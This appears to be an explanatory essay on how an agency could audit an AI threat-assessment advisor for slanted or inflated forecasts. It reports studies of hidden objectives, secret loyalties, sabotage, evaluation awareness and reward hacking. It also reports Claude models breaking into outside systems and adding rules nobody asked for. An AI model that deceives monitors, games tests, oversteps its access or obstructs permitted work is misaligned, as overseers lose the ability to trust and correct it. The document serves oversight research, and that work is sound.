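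A good record on minor matters is weaker evidence of honesty if an advisor with a hidden aim would have a similar record. Suppose an auditor thinks an advisor is equally likely to be honest or to have a hidden aim. An honest advisor always reports minor matters accurately, while one with a hidden aim does so 80 percent of the time. Ten accurate reports in a row multiply the odds of honesty by 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3, which raises the probability from 50 to about 90 percent. But if an advisor with a hidden aim would also report every minor matter accurately, the probability stays at 50 percent after the ten reports.

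The auditor should therefore group the forecasts by how much a slanted advisor could have gained from exaggerating the threat. For example, the auditor should separately score forecasts from the month before a decision on deployments. If only those forecasts lean toward alarm, the overall average could hide it.

In Sobel's model, an advisor can deceive its listener only once. Its information is perfect, so a false report must be a lie, and the listener never believes the advisor again. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to people whose private information is imperfect, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Listeners can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

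Honest intelligence assessments are often wrong, so, as with the missile tests, the auditor needs a long record to detect a slant. Suppose an honest advisor's warnings come true 70 percent of the time and a slanted advisor's 60 percent. The auditor would need about 133 warnings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the advisor is slanted. If better information raised those rates to 95 and 85 percent, about 43 warnings would be enough.

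Better collection therefore makes the advisor more accurate and easier to audit. Where the information can't improve, the auditor can give comparators the file behind a failed warning. If most of them would not have warned, the auditor learns something from that one case without waiting for the next 132.

Anderson and Smith studied a related contest, in which one side knows a secret and the other sees its actions only through noise. In one of their examples, an attacker prepares to invade at one of two places. More noise hides the attacker's choice for longer, and the attacker may spend resources to create some. But when the uninformed side learns more, the informed side exploits its advantage less intensively. An audit might similarly restrain an advisor that expected it, even if the audit was too weak to prove anything. However, an advisor and its reader are not enemies the way an attacker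 and a defender are.

Advisors may also behave well because they notice a test. Recent models often recognise evaluations. In 96 percent of episodes in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Staged tests, including fixed case files, are therefore less reliable, which favours audits of the briefs the advisor writes for real readers.

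### Passing a calibration test while steering the reader

Scoring real forecasts also has a gap, which Jain and Perchet (2026) model mathematically in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. In their model, a decision-maker trusts an expert as long as the expert's forecasts are calibrated. They ask how much an expert who knows the true probabilities can still influence the decisions.

In one of their examples, each day's weather has an 80 percent chance of matching the previous day's. A truthful forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A second forecaster says only 60 or 40 percent. To stay calibrated, this forecaster can say 60 percent on two thirds of the days when the true chance is 80 percent and on one third of the days when it is 20 percent, and say 40 percent on the rest. Rain then falls on (2/3 × 80) + (1/3 × 20) = 60 percent of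 the days with a 60 percent forecast. Both forecasters pass the calibration test, but the second reveals much less information.

Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run and for processes whose statistical pattern stays stable, calibration allows only this blending. The expert can mix dangerous days with safe ones but can't make the average forecast too high. A general drift toward alarm would therefore fail the test on any question with enough outcomes. But blending can still change what a leader does. In this invented example, a leader puts forces on higher readiness whenever the advisor gives a border clash at least a 25 percent chance.

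| Weeks out of 100 | True chance of a clash | Truthful forecast | Blended forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 quiet weeks | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 other quiet weeks | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| 20 tense weeks | 55% | 55% | 30% |

The blended forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because clashes follow 30 percent of the 30 percent forecasts. But the leader raises readiness in 40 weeks instead of 20, so the rival sees twice as many alerts. The leader also gets less warning in the weeks that really are tense.

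An auditor can expose the blending by splitting the forecasts according to evidence that the advisor didn't choose, such as how many of the rival's units had left their bases. Among the 30 percent forecasts made in quiet weeks, clashes follow only 5 percent of the time. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 15 such weeks, which would accumulate in about a year and a half. The Brier score would also worsen from 0.0875 to 0.1125, so an auditor who knew what score a truthful advisor could achieve would notice the problem.

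The test's tolerance can also hide large errors in a small share of forecasts. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out the most influential forecasts for a system that is allowed a small average calibration error. In the paper's main case, the best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay accurate in between. An average tolerance of 2 percentage points would allow errors of 20 points in a tenth of the briefs if the rest were accurate. The auditor should therefore score the most alarming forecasts separately, because errors there matter most to the reader.

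A long record can also hide a change in an advisor. Jain and Perchet consider a listener who learns from cumulative averages. In their example, the expert sends a "low" signal when the true chance of an event is 20 percent and a "high" signal when it is 80 percent, then swaps the two signals halfway through. By the end, the event has followed the low signal half the time, so the listener treats that signal as a sign of moderate risk, although it has meant an 80 percent chance since the swap. The expert's average payoff is about 2.5, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test.

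A CUSUM is a good defence against overstatement that follows a long accurate period. Its total can't fall below zero, so earlier accuracy can't offset later errors. Suppose an advisor is accurate for 100 weeks and then overstates the threat by 5 points for the next 20. The average error over all 120 weeks is only 0.8 points, but the CUSUM rises by about 50 points in those 20 weeks.

### What does subtlety cost?

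A drift slow enough to escape an audit for a while may also be too weak to change anyone's mind. The best direct evidence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

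The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, making the open conversation's effect about 11 times as large. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an open argument.

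Hiding the intent weakened persuasion less when people were choosing a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People using an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time. The figure was 61.2 percent with a chatbot that promoted those books, and 40.7 percent when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. Concealment removed about half of the chatbot's effect. It also roughly halved detection, measured by how accurately people could name the promoted books, from 17.9 to 9.5 percent.

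Individual shoppers could hardly see the covert steering, but an auditor with everyone's choices could. If sponsored books normally account for 22.4 percent of choices and now account for 40.7 percent, about 36 choices are enough on average for odds of 20 to 1 in favor of steering. The auditor has to know which books are sponsored. The equivalent in an audit for threat inflation is knowing which direction of drift to look for, which is easy. The auditor shouldn't treat a lack of complaints from readers as evidence that the briefs are fair.

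The auditor also should not rely on spotting manipulative language. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people. When researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people, it used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its responses. When they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, the figure fell to 8.8 percent, yet some people's beliefs still shifted. How often the model tried to manipulate people was a poor predictor of how well it succeeded.

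### Leaders who read one advisor for years

Eight weeks is short compared with a leader's term in office. If covert persuasion added 1 point every eight weeks and nothing faded, it would move opinion by 13 points in two years. But persuasion usually fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. If about 15 percent of each eight-week period's effect survived, the total after two years would be roughly 3 points. Both calculations are guesses, because nobody has run such an experiment for longer than a few months.

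A leader's situation also differs from that of someone chatting about economic policy. Most people already have opinions on taxes or trade and hear about them from many sources, and the chatbot could argue only when the subject came up. A weekly threat brief always covers its subject, and often describes events that the leader can't observe in any other way. The covert chatbot argued against its users' beliefs, whereas an alarming advisor might confirm what a leader already suspects.

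The largest difference is that an advisor can change a leader's estimate without arguing. If the brief puts the chance of a nuclear alert at 30 percent and the leader accepts the figure, it becomes the leader's own estimate. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore much better evidence about slanted wording and emphasis than about inflated estimates. It gives some reason to think that a leader could read loaded wording for two years without becoming much more alarmed, but almost no reason to think that the leader would ignore a rising estimate. Estimates are also the easiest thing for an auditor to track, using a trend test or a CUSUM, so the most influential kind of drift is probably one of the easier kinds to detect.

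Leaders have defences that the volunteers lacked, including strong views of their own and staff who disagree with one another. An agency could find out how well these defences work by asking officials, a few times a year, to write down their own estimates before they open the brief. If the advisor's figure has risen by 10 points and the officials' by 1, the drift has done little harm so far. If both have risen by 10, the advisor's drift may have influenced the officials, or they may have seen the same new evidence. Estimates from officials who cover the same rival but don't read the advisor's briefs would help show which.

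## If an audit finds a drift, can it tell why?

A trend test can show that an AI advisor's threat scores have risen by more than the evidence justifies, but not what caused the rise. An agency needs to know the cause before it responds. It can quickly delete a badly worded instruction, but that won't help if the advisor learned a bias in training.

### Six explanations for the same rise

The auditor can test most explanations by changing one thing at a time and asking the advisor to assess the same situation again.

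| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updated the model | Scores jump on the date of the update, often for several rivals at once | Rerun the old version on the same case files |
| The advisor retrieves different sources, perhaps including planted ones | Scores rise in live briefs but not on old case files | Swap the source pool, keeping the week and the model the same |
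| Readers reward alarm, or ask only alarming questions | Estimates are highest for readers who like alarming briefs, or fall when the question is neutral | Change the stated reader's opinions, and reword the question |
| The operator changed the instructions | Scores rise from the date of the change | Run the current model with the old instructions |
| The model learned a bias in training | Estimates are too high for every reader, whether or not a decision is near | Change the reader and the timing, and see whether the excess stays the same |
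| The model has a persistent aim | Estimates are highest when they could change a decision | Vary the reader's authority and how close the reader is to a decision |

These explanations overlap. Rerunning the old version may show that an update raised the scores, but the update could have done so by introducing a bias, an aim, or habits learned from readers' ratings. Causes can also strengthen each other. In this invented example, two versions of an advisor score the same week, using either the databases and websites the advisor searched two years ago or the ones it searches now.

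| | Old source list | Current source list |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 | 30 |
| Current version | 26 | 40 |

Changing only the model adds 6 points and changing only the sources adds 10, but changing both adds 20. An auditor who started from today's 40 and undid each change separately would attribute 10 points to the model and 14 to the sources, for a total of 24 points when the rise was only 20. The auditor should therefore run all four combinations of old and new model with old and new sources. Someone also has to judge the new sources, because they may contain true information that the old ones missed.

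The tests that change the reader are the most useful for finding an aim behind the drift, because the chance of an attack doesn't depend on who reads the assessment. Suppose the auditor gives the advisor the same case file twice, saying first that the reader is a historian and then that the reader will decide tomorrow whether to disperse the country's bombers. An honest advisor may write a more urgent brief for the second reader, but its estimate of the chance of an attack should stay the same.

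If the estimate is higher for decision-makers, the auditor should also vary the opinions those decision-makers hold. An advisor that has learned to please its readers would raise its estimate for a hawk and lower it for a dove, while one whose goal was confrontation would probably raise it for both. If the gap between two readers typically varies by 6 points from file to file, the auditor needs about 70 files for an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of 2 points.

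The advisor may be reacting to the test rather than to the reader. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming," or reasoning about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and their beliefs about the test's purpose may help explain the difference. The auditor can look for the same pattern in real briefs by comparing those written just before decisions with the rest. But leaders often make decisions because the danger has grown, so this comparison needs controls too.

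Even if the advisor does give different readers different assessments, that doesn't prove it has an aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An advisor could have learned to be even-handed in the kinds of conversation its developer trained it on and still be alarmist in briefs for senior officials, without any aim behind the difference.

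### Why outputs rarely establish intent

People can look at the same behaviour and disagree about the motive. *Anthropic thừa nhận Claude quá thận trọng*, a Vietnamese news report from Kiến Thức, reports that several startup founders accused Claude of obstructing their work, in one case by adding rules nobody had asked for. Anthropic's spokesman denied that the company had trained it to sabotage users. He mostly blamed excessive caution, especially on long tasks, where Claude can rigidly follow principles it has set for itself. An advisor with that habit could inflate threats for years without any motive for doing so.

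Asking the model why its assessments drifted may not reveal the cause. One of the founders said Claude had admitted that its actions were mistakes, but another founder, Drew Breunig, pointed out that chatbots tend to apologise even when they have done nothing wrong.

Investigators learn more when they can read what a model wrote to itself as it worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used a stolen password to take control of a stranger's computer, which looks like a deliberate attack.

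The model's reasoning suggested that it thought the target was part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had tried to quit the exercise eight times, and considered that the computer might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1 percent of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned it later, it said 79 percent of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise. These later answers would be weak evidence alone, but they match what the model wrote at the time.

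Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents the company had found by then to a security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning here means interpreting contrary evidence to fit the original belief. An advisor that did this could read inactivity at a warhead store as a sign of concealment, and an auditor could easily mistake the resulting threat inflation for a deliberate campaign.

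A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to why it reached an assessment. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Good behaviour on tests can also mislead investigators. A speaker in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but had recognised that they were tests.

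An auditor also needs to repeat each test many times. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs. If each run carried the same risk, an auditor would have had about a four-in-five chance of missing the behaviour in a single run, and would have needed 13 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

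### Can auditors find an objective that someone has hidden?

Researchers have studied this question by giving models secret objectives and asking others to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that had scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. In another experiment from 2025, auditors who could see only outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

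Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is fairly close to what an auditor of threat assessments might face. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding, succeeding if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
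|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and many answers with opening words chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and an adjustment inside the model meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the investigator's average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest group and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

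But these rates overstate how useful such an audit would be to an agency. If an auditor gave a minister ten theories about the advisor, at least nine would be false. Every model in the test also had something hidden to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report a problem in a model with nothing hidden.

In one of the hidden behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, but when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could also make an AI advisor write the user's messages. If the advisor kept inventing officials who were about to make a decision,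 the auditor would know to test the assessments it gives to such officials.

An auditor who sees a drift may still misunderstand it. Another model in the test became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries that described this directly, but misread it as flattery.

Narrow loyalties are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to secretly favour one politician, but only under certain conditions. Under those conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time. Auditors who had only the outputs and didn't know which politician the model favoured never found it. Even when they knew the name, their standard questions revealed the loyalty in at most 17 percent of attempts. A model that read samples of the training data picked out the planted examples, though less precisely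 as they became rarer.

An auditor who has measured a drift has an advantage over these investigators, because the auditor already knows which behaviour is suspicious. The auditor can list everyone who might gain from more alarm, such as a contractor or a foreign government, and test for each. The agency should also require the vendor to keep its training data and let the auditor search it.

Individual transcripts can reveal a model's aim better than a high average does. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher at Anthropic had two hours to judge five models, three of which colleagues had trained to sabotage the company. Working with an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts, he identified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the saboteurs.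 It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its averages and overall summary obscured them because even the two innocent models misbehaved fairly often. An auditor of threat assessments should likewise read the most suspicious briefs individually, even though the drift shows up only in the average.

All three saboteurs sometimes acted openly, and nobody had trained them to hide the sabotage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an advisor that conceals its aim.

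### What can an examination of the model itself add?

Researchers can test a suspected cause of a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity. Earlier research showed that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others. When OpenAI studied why, it found an internal pattern that becomes more active when this happens. Its researchers could reduce the misbehaviour by turning the pattern down, or increase it by turning the pattern up. If an auditor found a similar pattern linked to alarmed assessments, rerunning old case files with it turned down would show how much of the rise in threat ratings depended on it. This test would not show whether the pattern came from a bias or an aim.

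Tools of this kind aren't yet good enough to rely on. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best methods that used only the model's outputs beat every method that used its internals. The attempt to make models more honest did worse than ordinary conversation, partly because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have.

A vendor can also test a suspected cause by recreating it. According to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese trade report, Anthropic suspected that cheating during training had contributed to its models' misbehaviour, so it trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape from its test environment, attack other systems and change its own reward. The same model had shown nothing comparable before the training. This is strong evidence that such training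 can cause the behaviour, but Anthropic did not conclude that it was the only cause.

The same experiment could show whether training on readers' ratings had made an advisor alarmist. The vendor would take the version from before the drift, train one copy on those ratings and another on everything else in the update, and see which copy's threat scores rose.

### How often would a flagged drift be a campaign?

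If campaigns are rare, most drifts that an audit flags will have other causes, even if the audit is good. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI advisors, 10 are running a campaign, 100 have drifted by accident and 890 haven't drifted. An audit flags 80 percent of drifts of either kind and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It will flag 8 campaigns, 80 accidental drifts and about 44.5 advisors that haven't changed, or 132.5 in all. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged advisor is running a campaign is

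P(campaign if flagged) = P(flagged if campaign) × P(campaign) ÷ P(flagged) = 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ 0.1325 = 6%

The table adds a second audit on new briefs, with the same error rates, and then a test of whether estimates rise when a decision is near. The assumed flag rates for this last test are 70 percent for campaigns and 5 percent for other advisors.

| | Campaigns | Accidental drifts | No drift | Share that are campaigns |
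|---|---|---|---|---|
| All advisors | 10 | 100 | 890 | 1% |
| Flagged once | 8 | 80 | 44.5 | 6% |
| Flagged again on new briefs | 6.4 | 64 | 2.2 | 9% |
| Also more alarmed near decisions | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 58% |

Repeating the audit raises the probability that the drift is real from 66 to 97 percent, but it hardly helps show that a campaign caused it. The test near decisions helps much more with that, because it distinguishes deliberate drift from accidental drift. But by then, more than half of the ten campaigns have escaped detection.

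The result depends heavily on the invented starting figures. If only 1 advisor in 1,000 were running a campaign, the final share would be about 12 percent, and nobody knows the real proportion. The calculation also assumes that the audits' errors are independent. If the first audit raised a false alarm because it lacked a good control, the second probably would too.

An agency should therefore treat a confirmed drift as a fault and correct the inflated estimates, without accusing anyone of a campaign. It can do this long before it knows why the estimates rose.

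### The risks of believing a warning, and of ignoring one

Officials who act on inflated warnings may disperse missiles or shorten decision time over a danger that doesn't exist. But an advisor that has exaggerated for two years may still be right this week, and officials who discount a true warning could leave their forces exposed or dismiss a real fear, as the American estimates did in 1984.

A warning from an inflating advisor usually still contains some information. Suppose the chance of an attack is 5 percent before any warning, and the advisor warns 80 percent of the time when an attack is coming. If it also warns 10 percent of the time when none is coming, a warning raises the chance of an attack to about 30 percent. If inflation raises that false-warning rate to 40 percent, a warning still raises the chance to about 10 percent.

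Whether a 10 percent chance of attack justifies a precaution depends on how much harm the precaution would do if it were needless. If missing an attack would be 20 times as bad as taking the precaution needlessly, officials should take it whenever the chance is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. A 10 percent chance would easily justify checking the radar again. A precaution that might frighten the rival does more harm if it is needless. If missing an attack would be only five times as bad as taking such a precaution needlessly, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, and the inflated 10 percent warning does not justify it.

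### Would penalising alarm teach the advisor to under-warn?

Penalising only false alarms would probably make the advisor understate threats. Suppose the vendor trains it to minimise its squared forecasting error, but counts the error double when the event doesn't happen. If the advisor believes the chance of an attack is p, its best answer is p ÷ (2 − p), so it would report 18 percent when it believes 30, and 2.6 percent when it believes 5. The ordinary Brier score avoids this because it weights errors equally whether or not the event happens.

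Training directly against the audit is also risky. When Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, the model misbehaved less on that test but no less on separate audits. Anthropic warns that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. An advisor trained on the auditor's case files might likewise assess those files calmly but still give real readers alarming answers. The vendor should therefore never train on those files.

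Human analysts can learn a similar lesson from how an agency corrects its reports. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade. The CIA (2026) said the reports fell short of its analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. An internal review reached the same conclusion.

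Critics thought the correction was itself political. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner objected that the retractions had been recommended by political appointees rather than intelligence professionals, who should make such judgments. Lawfare published criticism that the director had offered no evidence. The CIA posted redacted versions of three of the reports, and several former officials who read them questioned the agency's reasons, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The commentary also warns that analysts may learn which conclusions are acceptable.

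An AI advisor could literally learn this if its vendor trained it on an archive from which the agency had removed the retracted reports. A better correction would leave the original report in place and add the revised estimate, the reason for the change and the size of the measured drift. The agency should also correct reports that understated the threat, and officials whose policies the reports affect should not decide on corrections.

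### Steps short of withdrawal

The mildest response is for the agency to print a comparator's estimate beside the advisor's for a few months, so that readers see 30 percent and 12 percent together and ask what explains the gap. Readers would still see the advisor's warning if it were correct, and the agency can start before anyone knows the cause of the drift.

The auditor should meanwhile check whether the same fault affected other briefs, and shouldn't assume the first search found every case. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases of models breaking into outside systems and found three. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million most suspicious, found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. An agency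 should also bring in an outside investigator, since its own staff may have written the instructions or ratings that caused the drift.

If the current version of the model is the likely cause, the agency can return to an earlier one. Developers already do this during training. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating, according to @IT. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found that more than 10 percent of them involved cheating, were broken or had other faults.

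Going back to an older version of the advisor won't help if new sources or instructions are causing the inflated assessments, and the older version may misjudge a weapon that wasn't in its training data. Before switching, the agency should test the older version on recent case files, including some that deserve a warning, to make sure that it still gives one.
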